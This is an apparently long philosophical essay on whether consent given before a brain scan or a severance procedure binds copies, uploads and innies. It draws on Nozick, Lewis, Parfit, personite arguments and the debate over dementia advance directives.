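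Gäb raises a different doubt. Suppose a cable made your brain mirror his, so that you saw the flower on his table exactly as he did and had the same thoughts and feelings. There would still be two experiences, yours and his. He concludes that what makes an experience *mine* is separate from its content, and that nobody knows what carries this quality from one moment to the next. An upload would remember his past and insist that it was him, but it might be wrong. If so, the copy's memory of signing is weak evidence that it was the one who signed. But Gäb admits that he doesn't know how his own self continues from one day to the next either, so his doubt applies to the original as well as to the copy.

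Future science might also find a reason to prefer one branch. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) assumes for the sake of argument that several emulations of one brain can all keep the person's identity, but draws a comparison with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, it might have been reasonable to say that a child's father was simply the man who accepted the role. Genetics didn't prove this wrong, but it gave courts and families something else to care about. A theory of consciousness might similarly give people a reason to favour only one successor.

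### Inheriting a signature

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argues that a later person is you if she continues you closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. He calls this person your *closest continuer*. If two candidates are equally close, neither is you.

Acevedo's case is easy for Nozick. The man who went home had Acevedo's mind and body, while the copy had only his mind, so the man was Acevedo. The copy's memory of signing is accurate except that Acevedo, not the copy, signed. David Kim's upload had no rival with a better claim to be David, so if it was close enough to David to count at all, it was David and had signed.

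But if Acevedo had died in the scanner, his copy would have been the closest continuer and would count as having signed, although nothing about the copy itself would have been different. This conflicts with an intuition that Williams (2011) describes in *Part-Intrinsicality*: whether you survive seems to depend on what goes on with you, and not on what happens around you. It seems at least as odd that whether a copy agreed to something should depend on whether the original survived the scan.

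The result is also open to abuse. A laboratory could make a copy count as the signer, even if the copy denies having signed, by arranging for the original to die before the copy wakes up. A sympathetic technician could free a copy from the agreement by starting a second one, since the two would tie and neither would count as the signer.

A defender of Nozick might compare this to inheritance. A cousin gets the house only if the owner left no children, and nobody objects that her claim depends on other people. This fairly describes how the copy might come to hold Acevedo's rights and debts. But inheriting the house doesn't mean that the cousin signed the dead man's letters. If the copy's position is like hers, it has taken over an agreement that somebody else made, and the laboratory can no longer say that the copy itself agreed.

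Simon's case shows that the theory also needs a rule about timing. He went home after his scan and died a month later, in June 2015, and his copy woke in 2104. If only people alive in 2104 are candidates, the copy may be Simon's closest continuer, in which case it agreed to the scan. If the man who went home had already taken that place, the copy is not Simon's continuer and did not agree.

Under the rule that branching ends identity, once the copy is running, neither it nor the man who goes home is the person who signed. Parfit describes an ordinary division as involving three people, the original and two new ones. If that is right, the man who goes home can't be held to the agreement, and it is unclear why anyone should ask him for permission to make duplicates.

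### Counting the signers

The five accounts agree that there was one person before David's destructive scan and one afterwards, and that the upload had signed. They disagree about Acevedo, and they would also disagree about David if Logorhythms had started a second upload from the same scan.

| | People in Acevedo's scanner | People afterwards, with one copy running | Who can say "I signed" | If David had two uploads |
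|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared stages** | Two, who look like one | Two | The man and the copy | Both signed |
| **Stage theory** | One | Two | The man and the copy | Both signed |
| **Branching identity** | One | Two | The man and the copy | Both signed |
| **Closest continuer** | One | Two | The man | Neither signed |
| **No branching** | One | Two, both new | Nobody | Neither signed |

On the first three accounts, Mark Sarang gained nothing by killing himself on the day of his scan. The copy on the ARK would have been able to look back on his life as its own whether or not he died, so his death only ended the other branch.

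On the same three accounts, the copy shares the original's past only up to the scan. So no copy agreed to the permissions Acevedo later gave other laboratories, or to Simon's decision to let Munshi keep his file. Acevedo's wish to have every copy deleted also belonged only to him.

David agreed to everything before his scan, which should have put Logorhythms in the strongest position of all, but the company then wiped the upload's memory. Under these theories, an upload can say "I signed" because of its psychological links to the signer, and Wiley thinks that erasing all of someone's memories destroys that person's identity. So the more thoroughly Logorhythms cut the upload off from David's life, the weaker the company's claim that the upload had agreed to anything.

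### What a shared stage can agree to

Lewis hoped to reconcile two beliefs about survival: that what we care about is psychological continuity with someone in the future, and that we care about being that person. Parfit, who held that identity is not what matters, argued that Lewis had failed.

On Lewis's theory, two people shared the stage of Simon that lay in Munshi's scanner, hoping to live. One died a month later, in June, and the other woke up under the sea in 2104. Lewis says that the first man had what matters in survival because his stage in the scanner was joined to stages far in the future. Parfit accepts that the early stage and the late one belong to the same person, but asks whether this isn't "the wrong person". The man who died is not the man who woke, even if they once shared a body and a mind.

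Lewis replied in his 1983 postscript that the shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it cannot want one thing for the first and another for the second. Neither of them could have had the ordinary wish that *he*, in particular, should survive. The nearest available wish is plural, either the weak wish that at least one of us should survive or the strong wish that all of us should. Lewis thought we really have the weak wish. He tested this with an insurance scheme from Justin Leiber's book *Beyond Rejection*. The insurer records your mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who finds this fairly satisfactory, apart from worries about the new body, has mainly the weak wish.

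If the shared stage can't want something for the copy alone, it presumably can't consent for the copy alone either. When Acevedo said "you may experiment on me", the word "me" did not single out either of the two people who shared the thought. Lewis says that when a person who doesn't expect to divide thinks "let me survive", the wish rests on a mistake, because there is no single "me" for it to be about. Ordinary signed consent would rest on the same mistake. To cover the copy, the consent would have to be plural. The weak plural, "you may experiment on at least one of us", would not be enough because it doesn't specify which one, so the laboratory would need permission to experiment on any of them.

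Even if Acevedo gave that permission, he could hardly have bargained well for the copy. A student accepts a hard year for the sake of a good career because she will have both. Under Acevedo's agreement, one person got the honours and forty-two years of freedom, and another got the work. The stage of Acevedo that signed was like a lawyer who represents both parties to a contract and cannot tell them apart, so it could not take the second person's side against the first.

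The best reply compares the scan to drawing lots. Sailors who agree that the loser will climb the mast have each consented, although nobody negotiated for the loser in particular. If Acevedo knew that he might end up either at home or in the computer, and accepted both outcomes, then both the original and the copy accepted the risk. People can make that kind of choice, at least when the burden is small. But the comparison fits less well with Acevedo's millions of copies, because nearly everyone who signed was going to end up as a copy, whereas with a single copy one of the two signers goes home.

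Lewis might say that the copy had no separate interests at the time because it had no separate wishes. Sider responds with the case of a man in a coma who will recover in a year and then be tortured. The man can't want anything now, but he still has an interest in what will happen to him. By the same reasoning, the copy had interests of its own on the day of the scan, even though it couldn't speak for itself. Doctors look for a proxy when a patient can't speak for himself, but this view was supposed to make a proxy unnecessary.

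### What people say about persisting as two

Philosophers often treat it as obvious that one person can't be in two places at once. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri ran six online experiments with 656 adults in the United States to test whether other people agree.

In the first, a man called Derek steps into a teletransporter on Earth, which scans him and sends the information elsewhere. Half the participants read that one figure stepped out on Venus and hugged Derek's wife, while another stepped out on Mars and hugged his mother. Asked to choose the best description, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets. The other half read that only one figure emerged, on Venus, and that a delivery person visited the mother. Of these, 86% said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother.

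Weaver and Turri then varied the story. When the two figures spent a second, an hour or a week fetching a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars, 82% agreed that the same person had fetched both. When one figure gained weight and the other either lost or gained weight, 78% still agreed. In a short version with exact clock times, 88% agreed, compared with 8% when a maid fetched the trousers. The results were weaker when surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. Most participants again said that he hugged both women, but only 51% placed him in both recovery rooms.

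If ordinary judgement is a guide, a copy can be the person who signed. Most participants went further than Lewis or Sider would, saying that one person did both errands. Lewis and Sider think that the figures on Venus and Mars are different people who share a past. The participants' answer is closer to an idea Parfit considered and rejected, in which the original survives as a single person with two bodies and a divided mind.

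However, Derek's situation is much more benign than Acevedo's. Derek wants to be in both places, whereas Acevedo ended up wanting his copies deleted. In the four experiments about errands, both figures return and a single man steps out on Earth with everything he went to fetch, but Acevedo's copies never rejoin him. None of the stories describes an original who stays at home while a copy goes to work, or two figures who come to want different things. Weaver and Turri suggest testing whether people would still see one person after the two had formed different memories and preferences, or after decades apart.

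People who work on preserving the dying for possible revival also tend to think that an upload could be the same person. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of the 46 practitioners they invited. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that an ideal emulation of a preserved brain would be genuine revival with continuous experience, and three more leaned that way. Five leaned towards or held the opposite view, and one was unsure. The respondents have a stake in revival being possible. They were also asked to consider emulation as a way of reviving themselves, or someone they knew who had signed up for preservation. No living original would remain in such a case, so the answers bear more on David's upload than on Acevedo's copy.

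Philosophers are less confident. In a poll that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% of them thought teletransportation would be death and 35.2% thought the traveller would survive.

Believing that the copy will be you is also a reason for caution. McKenzie and colleagues note that people who believe this may worry more about the danger of their minds being run on a system controlled by someone with other interests. If Acevedo had believed it in 2031, he would have had as much reason to ask who would keep the file as whether the scanner was safe.

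## The view that identity is the wrong test

Whether Miguel Acevedo's copy signed depends on how many people were in his scanner, and theories of personal identity disagree about the number. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the number matters much less than it seems to. If he is right, whether the copy *is* Acevedo is the wrong question to ask about Acevedo's agreement.

### Half a brain each

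Parfit's argument starts with an imaginary operation. You are one of triplets, and your two brothers have irreversible brain damage. The halves of your brain happen to do the same work, so a surgeon puts one half into each brother. Two men wake up with your memories, character and plans.

As in other cases of branching, you can't be both men, and nothing here favours either, so it seems that you have not survived. But if only one half of your brain had been transplanted successfully, most people would say that you had survived, and Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nearly everything worth having in ordinary survival is still there, twice over. Parfit concluded that what we care about in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called *Relation R*, rather than identity.

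Unlike identity, Relation R can link one person to several later people at once, and part of it, connectedness, comes in degrees. Connectedness consists of direct links such as memories and intentions. You have far more of these links to the person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow than to the person who will have your name in forty years.

Parfit also thought it made no difference whether a brain or a scanner carried these links forward. The cause looks trivial in itself, so if identity depends on it, identity can't be what matters. Mark Johnston replied that the argument can be reversed. If people need their own brains to go on existing, then having the same brain matters for that reason, even if it looks trivial in itself. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, adds a comparison with pain. Suppose pain turned out to be activity in one kind of nerve fibre and not in a slightly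 thicker kind. Thickness seems unimportant now, but nobody would say so after that discovery. Johnston's reply is a difficulty for anyone who applies Parfit's view to Acevedo's copy. It doesn't undermine the case of the triplets or the application of the view to Helly, because in both of these living brain tissue carries the mind.

One could go further than Parfit and argue that if identity is not a deep fact, we have no reason to care about our own futures. Parfit called this the Extreme Claim and thought it could be defensibly accepted or rejected. Accepting it would undermine even ordinary consent, because a form a patient signed at nine could not authorise an operation on them at ten. Anyone who uses Parfit's view to decide when consent is valid therefore has to accept his Moderate Claim, that Relation R can give us the reason to care about our futures that people thought identity gave.

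### The Russian nobleman

If an earlier self has authority because of its links to a later one, that authority may weaken as the links do. Parfit explored this idea in "Later Selves and Moral Principles" (1973). In his best-known example, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which only his wife's consent can revoke. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as gone and of the man asking as a corrupted later self.

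In an example of Parfit's, a young Russian signs a document that will give away the land he is due to inherit, and which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He has her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind and asks her to revoke it. In middle age he does ask. Although she has been married to one man throughout, his wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there. Parfit thought this view was understandable.

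Lumon could compare itself to the wife, since it made its agreement with Helena, who asked for the severed job, and Helly is the one begging to leave. But the nobleman's claim that his older self would be someone else also counts against him, because he signs the land away before he inherits it. If the older man really is somebody else, the young man has given away another person's inheritance. The promise explains why the wife might owe something to the young man, but it doesn't explain why the older one should lose his estate, though the peasants' poverty might justify that. Similarly, the less Helly has in common with Helena, the more natural it is for Lumon to see its agreement as with Helena alone, and the harder it is to see what right Helena had to include Helly in it.

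The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another worry, raised by Bernard Williams, that links between selves come in degrees but promises do not. Consent has the same difficulty. A surgeon either may operate or may not, and learning that the patient is forty per cent bound by last year's form would not help her decide. Perhaps the degree of connection could affect how much the consent covers. A man might be able to commit a distant later self to a dental appointment but not to a career. Doctors already treat competence in a similar way when they require more understanding for harder decisions.

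### A new copy and a new innie

By Parfit's measure, Acevedo's copy is closer when it first starts to the man who volunteered than Acevedo himself was ten years later. The volunteer seems to have had as much authority over the copy's first morning as over his own next morning. The same goes for Simon Jarrett's copy.

By the time Acevedo died, he had lived through forty-two years that a fresh copy knew nothing about. If authority depends on connection, his later wish to have the copies deleted had less authority over them than his youthful enthusiasm did. This result is awkward because only the older Acevedo knew what had happened to the copies.

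An identity test would also let operators keep consent valid by repeatedly restarting the copy. A copy that works for years will gradually become less like Acevedo, the volunteer. An operator who shuts it down every Friday and restarts the scan on Monday will begin each week with a worker as close to Acevedo as on the first day. It would be very strange if destroying a week of somebody's life kept the consent form valid. Close connection to the person who signed may be necessary for consent to carry over, but it can't be enough.

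Helly starts much further from Helena, because she has none of her memories. Helena intended to work on the severed floor, and Helly does work there, but not because she remembers deciding to. They grow further apart over the months as they form separate memories. It is hard to say how far apart they are on the first day, because Relation R has no unit of measurement. Someone who cares more about character than memory would put them fairly close, since the threats they exchange over Helly's fingers suggest that they have a good deal in common.

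### Harming yourself later

The second consequence of Parfit's view for consent concerns imprudence. If a boy takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer in fifty years, most people would call him foolish but would not say he had wronged anyone. On Parfit's view, the boy's weak links to the old man he will become may justify his caring less about that man, which makes it harder to call the boy even foolish.

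Parfit still criticized great imprudence, but on moral grounds rather than prudential ones. If the old man he will become is almost like another person to the boy, the boy should treat him as he ought to treat other people, and it is wrong to harm other people without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is less radical than it sounds. People already care less about their distant futures and think great imprudence is wrong, so Parfit's main change is to classify it as a moral wrong.

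This change weakens Helena's simplest defence, that she has done nothing to anyone but herself. She has selfish reasons to spare Helly an unbearable week if the two are close, and moral reasons if they are distant. She can't cite their distance as a reason not to worry about Helly and then cite their shared body to avoid blame. The non-identity problem may still partly excuse her for creating Helly.

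### An agent nobody hired

Jimmy Alfonso Licon, a philosopher at Arizona State University, reaches a similar conclusion through economics. Licon's *To Thine Own Selves Be True* describes severance as a *principal–agent problem*, which arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different incentives. A banker, for example, may make trades that enrich her and cost her client money. In *Severance* the outie is the agent, who decides on the operation, the job and whether to stay in it, and who gets the pay. The innie is the principal, who has to live with those decisions.

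People often avoid finding out how their choices harm others because it would spoil their opinion of themselves. Licon points out that this normally takes some effort, such as looking away or making excuses, whereas the chip does it automatically. Mark's outie can sincerely believe that he is a decent man because everything that would show otherwise happens in the basement, and he remembers none of it.

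The comparison is imperfect because clients choose their bankers and can sack them, whereas no innie appointed an outie. An outie is closer to a guardian. If anything, this strengthens Licon's complaint, since we usually expect more of guardians than of bankers.

Licon proposes the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would want them to treat you. Critics of the rule say that people want different things, so a masochist who followed it would hurt other people. Licon thinks this objection is much weaker when the two parties share a body and a temperament and overlap psychologically. Because the argument depends on how alike they are, it applies whether or not Helly is the same person as Helena. Helena would not want to wake up on a table in a locked office without knowing her own name, so she should not do that to Helly. The rule should work even better for a fresh copy, which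 is more like its original than any innie is like its outie.

But being like Helena did not help Helly much. Within hours, Helena saw her trying to escape and sent her back in. Licon blames incentives, so he also offers outies a selfish reason to treat their innies well. Innies can guess what their outies think of them from the food, the amount of freedom and the way managers speak to them, and an innie who feels exploited may rebel. Good treatment is a believable sign of respect because it requires some sacrifice.

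I doubt this would work at Lumon, where the company arranges the food and the managers.

An innie who enjoys a waffle party can't tell whether it reflects the outie's goodwill or just the company's budget. Dylan's outie gave a clearer sign of goodwill when he wrote his innie a letter. Acevedo lacked even an outie's selfish reason to care how his copies were treated, because a copy that stopped working could not harm him.

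Licon does not think severance is always wrong. A security operative might choose it so that nobody could force secrets out of her, and both of her selves might approve. Licon judges severance by whether the outie treats the innie as someone with a stake in the arrangement or as a tool.

### The people who never reach Budapest

Licon supports the case for innies with the familiar idea that we already owe duties to our future selves, such as saving for retirement. Johnston argued that duties within a single life can become excessive. His *personite problem*, from two papers of 2016 and 2017, starts from Lewis's view that a person extends through time and consists of stages. If Mark's whole life is a real thing, so is the stretch of it that ends next month. Johnston calls such a stretch a *personite*, something very like a person that lasts for only part of a person's life.

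Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument that personites matter morally:

1. Every possible person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, either both have moral status or neither does.
3. For every personite, there could have been a person exactly like it.
4. So every personite has moral status.

The third premise is less odd than it looks. A person could in principle come into existence fully formed, as Athena did, and anyone can die suddenly. Someone who appeared when the personite begins and died when it ends would differ from it only in that more of Mark's life comes before the personite, after it, or both.

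Suppose that Mark is going to Budapest for three months next summer and takes a month-long course in Hungarian. He finds the course miserable, but once he is in Budapest he is glad he took it. The personite that ends with the last lesson suffers through the course and never sees Budapest. There are a great many personites like this. Mark may not force strangers to work for a month to improve his holiday, so it is hard to see why he may do this to personites. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* quotes Johnston's conclusion that ordinary prudence would be "steeped in great wronging".

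Personites also raise a problem about consent. Kaiserman notes that the intimacies of close friendship would affect personites that began too recently to have taken part in the friends' earlier consent. According to Kowalczyk, Johnston also argues that personites can't give informed consent to what happens to them. Noonan (2025) suggests one reason to worry about this in *The personite problem remains*. A short-lived being that shares all of a person's thoughts cannot consider what it wants for itself, so it may not be an autonomous agent.

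### Whether the innies' complaint proves too much

Helly's complaint sounds similar to the personites'. She does the work, someone else gets the evening off, and nobody asked her. If that is enough to show that Helena wronged her, Mark seems to wrong his personites whenever he studies grammar. If the personites' complaint is silly, Lumon can ask why anyone should take Helly's seriously.

One reply is that there are no personites. Olson described the same beings in 2010 under the name "subpeople", but an animalist can say that the only thinking being in Mark's chair is an animal that will still exist in Budapest. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* defends a similar reply using the example of a professorship. We could talk as if "the Grote Professor" were a single being who was Canadian for ten years, is now British, and did not exist while the post was vacant. Talking this way would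 not mean that there was a second thinker in the professor's office. Animalism rules out personites, but it also rules out Helly as a being distinct from Helena, so it can't explain why Helly has a complaint of her own.

Kaiserman accepts that personites exist but denies that they have moral status. On Sider's theory, each person is a momentary stage, so no long stretch of stages is exactly like any possible person, which makes Johnston's third premise false. Noonan (2022) replies that Johnston's argument can be reworked to threaten this theory too. Kowalczyk objects that the theory includes all the same objects and only applies the word "person" to different ones.

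Kowalczyk's own reply better distinguishes Helly from the personites. He suggests that a later benefit makes up for an earlier burden to the extent that Relation R links whoever bears the burden to whoever gets the benefit. The personite that ends with the last Hungarian lesson has the closest possible links to the man who then packs for Budapest. Montminy and Russo (2024), in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites*, defend the related view that suffering and compensation belong primarily to stages, and only derivatively to persons and personites.

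Part of Montminy and Russo's case is that a personite gets what it wants when the person later benefits. Noonan objects with the example of making his seven-year-old daughter do her homework. A carefree child may have no wishes about her career at twenty-one, and a fat dog on a diet has no wishes about its future either. This is a fair objection to relying on wishes. It is less damaging to Kowalczyk's principle, which can also count memory and character, though those may also link a small child only weakly to the adult.

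If something like Kowalczyk's principle is right, Helena's evenings do little to compensate Helly for her days. He describes a man who saves hard in his twenties for a holiday, and whose memory and character change sharply around his fortieth birthday. One month off at thirty-five might compensate the young saver better than two months at forty-five, because his links to the man of forty-five are weaker. The links between Helly and Helena weaken like this every day at a quarter past five. Helly benefits from Helena eating and sleeping for both of them, but she gets very little from Helena's salary.

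Under this principle, the honours Acevedo received after the scan could compensate him for an uncomfortable hour in the scanner, but they could not compensate a copy for years of menial work, because only the original Acevedo received them.

Another, simpler difference is that a personite can't disagree with the person it is part of. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* observes that even if an oracle told us personites existed, we would still think that Mark may make his own personite learn Hungarian, and that his neighbour may not enrol Mark in the class without his consent. Mark can object to the neighbour's plan, but his personite can't object to Mark's, because it has no thought at the time that Mark lacks. If it is tired of Hungarian grammar, so is he, and he can leave the class. Helly, by contrast, wanted to leave while Helena wanted her to stay.

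So the complaint that one being works and another benefits proves too much on its own. Helly can add that she has only weak links to the woman who benefits, and that she refused. An innie who likes the job can add only that the links are weak.

### Which relation consent follows

Kowalczyk thinks that behind the problem of personites is a more basic puzzle about why it should matter at all whether a burden and its reward fall within one life. Even if each of us were an immaterial soul, we could still ask why a benefit to that soul next year should make up for its pain today.

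The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things that moral rules might be about: the human animal, the person who lasts as long as psychological continuity does, the shorter-lived self with strong direct connections, and the momentary experiencer. Marya Schechtman thinks all our practical concerns attach to a single thing, a human being living a human life, whom other people name, dress and sing to before he can remember anything, and may still visit after he has forgotten them.

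David Shoemaker argues that different practical concerns depend on different relations. A mother who sits with her son in a permanent vegetative state is not mistaken about whom she is visiting, though little of his mind remains. Fear of tomorrow's pain, however, seems to depend on which mind will feel it. If Shoemaker is right, a theory that explains one of these concerns need not explain the other, or explain consent.

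Consent to a procedure may work differently from consent to an experience. Permission to cut into a body plausibly goes with the body, even if someone else later wakes up in it. Helena agreed to the drilling, so it would be odd for Helly to say that the surgeon had assaulted her before she first woke up. Agreement to endure something, such as boredom or confinement, makes sense mainly because the person agreeing expects to go through it, or has close ties to whoever will. On this account, Helena's consent could cover the operation but almost none of Helly's working week. Acevedo's could cover the first days of a copy's life, spent on the sort of research he had in mind, but less and less of what came after.

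Shoemaker's approach risks letting everyone pick the relation that suits them. Lumon would choose the body, and Helly would choose memory. One way to limit this is to ask what consent is for. Consent gives people some control over what others may do to them, so it would be strange for it to depend on a relation that takes that control away from whoever has to live with the result.

Refusal may not depend on any link to the past. Helly had no memories of Helena's life when she first walked to the stairwell, but she still knew she wanted to leave.

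## Can an earlier agreement override a present refusal?

Suppose Lumon is right that Helly is Helena and, by the same argument, Acevedo's copy is Acevedo. Then nobody has consented on anyone else's behalf. But a patient who has agreed to surgery can still change her mind, so Lumon has to explain why a person's earlier agreement should outweigh what she wants now.

In medicine, an earlier agreement sometimes overrides a present refusal. An *advance directive* is a document in which a competent person makes decisions about her medical care in case she loses competence. If she develops dementia and then seems to want something else, her doctors have to decide whether to follow the directive or her apparent present wishes.

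### Margo

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended advance directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993). His example was Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant 2024) describes her as unable to remember her carers' names and listening to the same songs again and again. She also read, painted and seemed to be one of the happiest people her trainee doctor had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, years before she fell ill, had refused in writing any treatment that would prolong her life with dementia, and that she then caught an illness that could easily be cured. He thought the doctors should follow the directive and let her die.

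Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in having pleasant experiences, such as playing softball or seeing *Casablanca*. *Critical interests* are interests in the things that make a life go well as a whole, such as raising children, keeping close friends or dying with dignity. People often give up pleasure for these. He also thought we respect people's autonomy, for example by letting them smoke, because this lets them live by their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer shape her life this way, so he argued that doctors respect her autonomy by doing what she decided when she could.

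This would suit Helena. She has a family, a position and plans for the company, while Helly, on her first morning, has little except a strong wish to leave.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo would suffer a clear harm for the sake of interests she no longer cares about. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* (Rutenkröger, 2025) reports that Dresser also doubts that most people divide their interests as Dworkin does, since they mostly adapt to whatever happens to them.

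The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska gave a different answer, which helps Helly more. She argued that someone can lose much of her memory and still have values, because she can still judge what is worth doing. One of her examples is a patient who could not name the day of the week or find the bathroom, but who wanted to volunteer for research because she thought she should help other people. Her belief counts as a conviction even if she later forgot it. Innies have convictions too, and they remember them the next day. Irving loves Burt, and Helly is prepared to lose her fingers rather than go on working for people who ignore her.

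Dresser also raised an objection that philosophers call the "someone else" problem. If dementia breaks enough psychological links, the patient may no longer be the person who signed. Allen Buchanan accepted that a directive has authority only over the person who wrote it, but he thought that very little continuity was enough to make the patient that person. If even that little were gone, he argued, there would usually be no person left, rather than a new one with rights of her own. Lumon can't use this second argument, because Helly is obviously a person even if she isn't Helena. David DeGrazia's answer suits Lumon better. Like Olson, he held that each of us is a human organism, so the person who signed still exists however much of her mind has gone.

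### The Dutch case

In 2016 Marinou Arends, a Dutch geriatrician, ended the life of a seventy-four-year-old woman with severe dementia. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call her Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When she was diagnosed herself in 2012, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. She renewed it in 2015 with a new opening that asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". The printed form also included a sentence accepting that a doctor might act on the request even though she "might have changed [her] mind had [she] been fully conscious".

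She entered a nursing home in March 2016 against her will. At night she walked the corridors, banging on doors in search of her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. Once, she looked bewildered and said that this would be going too far.

Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family. They all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her situation met the conditions in the directive. On the morning of her death, Arends slipped a sedative into her coffee without telling her what was going to happen. Later, while Arends was injecting another drug, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law gently laid her back. Arends took the movement for a reflex.

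Prosecutors charged Arends in 2019, with murder as the alternative charge. The district court in The Hague acquitted her. It found that a directive that a patient wrote while competent can legally replace the request she can no longer make, and that a doctor does not have to ask an incompetent patient to confirm it. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020.

It is hard to think of a ruling that gives an earlier signature more power. But Mrs Cornel did not understand what euthanasia was and could not recognise herself in a mirror, so asking her to confirm the request would have made little sense. She was also suffering badly, so following the directive and relieving her distress required the same act. The courts did not have to decide what to do about a patient who, like Margo, was content. Wijsbek and Nys support the ruling, but they sympathise with people who find it reprehensible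 to kill a conscious person who doesn't know what is about to happen.

Carers elsewhere have given directives less weight. Margot Bentley, a nurse in British Columbia who had often seen people linger with Alzheimer's, asked in 1991 for "no nourishment or liquids" if she became incurably ill. Her nursing home spoon-fed her for years while her daughters pleaded with the home and the courts to end the feeding. In *New VSED Advance Directive*, Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on her wording, which did not mention spoon-feeding or what to do if she opened her mouth and swallowed. They have written a form that asks people to decide these questions in advance, including what carers should do if the patient later seems to want food.

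They also describe two women who chose not to depend on others honouring such a form. One of them, Cindy, a palliative care doctor, stopped eating and drinking while she was still competent, giving up "a few good days to avoid bad years". She could not be sure that her carers would follow her earlier wishes once she had dementia.

### What people decide for Robin

Brian Earp, Ivar Hannikainen and two colleagues ran an experiment to find out what the public thinks. Participants read about Robin, who had signed a directive refusing treatment and was now living happily with dementia but had a fatal, easily curable illness. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly everyone who thought Robin was still "her true self" wanted doctors to treat her. Participants who thought she was no longer her true self were more divided and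 relied on the directive more often, according to *New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making* (Toomey, 2022).

This is nearly the reverse of Buchanan's rule. He thought a directive could bind the patient only if she was still the person who signed it. The participants seem to have reasoned that if she was still herself, she had simply changed her mind, as people are allowed to do. Mark's outie insists that there is no other Mark, and by the participants' reasoning, that would be a good reason to let Mark quit when he asks to at work.

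In a larger experiment, reported in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans to imagine that they, their best friend or a stranger had stated a preference about treatment. Decades later in the scenario, that person has Alzheimer's and a fatal illness that doctors might be able to cure, and now wants the opposite. Most participants followed the later preference.

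| Whose treatment | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later wish to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **A stranger's** | 78% | 64% |
| **Best friend's** | 77% | 63% |
| **Their own** | 59% | 54% |
| **All participants** | 72% | 60% |

The patients in these stories had forgotten a great deal and generally didn't recognise their families. If their wishes count for this much, it is hard to see why Helly's should count for less. But the participants' answers may partly reflect sympathy for how the patients felt, because the patients who wanted treatment were happy and those who refused it were depressed. Also, nobody in the stories was making money from the earlier decision.

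The rows show that participants were more willing to overrule their own later selves than other people's, which matters for Helena. Most participants were in their twenties, thirties or forties, and they were imagining themselves in their seventies, so their position was roughly that of an original before a scan. An original may therefore be the person least inclined to let a later self change its mind.

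### Enough mind left to change

On the Blog of the APA, Manninen compares the dispute over directives with the one between innies and outies. The outie who refuses a resignation is like the "then-self" who wrote the directive, and the innie who asks to resign is like the "now-self" who wants something else. She asks her bioethics students which self should have the final say.

Comparing the earlier agreement to an advance directive fits the conflict, but directives are meant to take effect when a patient can no longer decide. Helly understands what her job involves, gives reasons for leaving and still wants to leave the next day. Many patients who refuse surgery show no more capacity to decide than that. She lacks information about her life outside, but Lumon could give it to her.

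People who defend directives usually rely on this difference. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh compares dementia with the conversion of Saul, a persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul. Saul's old values stopped counting because Paul had rejected them, whereas a patient with severe dementia has lost sight of her old values without rejecting them. Wijsbek and Nys quote another bioethicist, who says that by the time she might change her mind, "you don't have enough mind left to change".

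*Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) makes a similar argument using Harry Frankfurt's idea of a *second-order volition*, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but want not to act on the craving. The paper gives priority to the earlier self in most cases, particularly when the later self can no longer form such desires and so can't meaningfully reject the old values. Irving can clearly still form them, since he wanted to leave Lumon but decided, after listening to Dylan, not to act on that wish yet.

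In *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, Persad (2020) argues that there are good reasons to honour many directives even if dementia transforms what people care about. None of those reasons has to apply to someone who is competent to decide, so one can think that directives should bind patients with severe dementia and also think that an innie may revoke an earlier agreement.

Lumon's best reply is that Helly lost access to Helena's values because of a chip, rather than rejecting them. The ethicist Karin Jongsma draws the same distinction in dementia, between choosing new values and losing old ones. An athlete who can no longer run may decide to care about something else, and we should respect that. A patient who forgets what she cared about has made no such decision, and Jongsma thinks her remaining values should not take priority just because they are the ones left.

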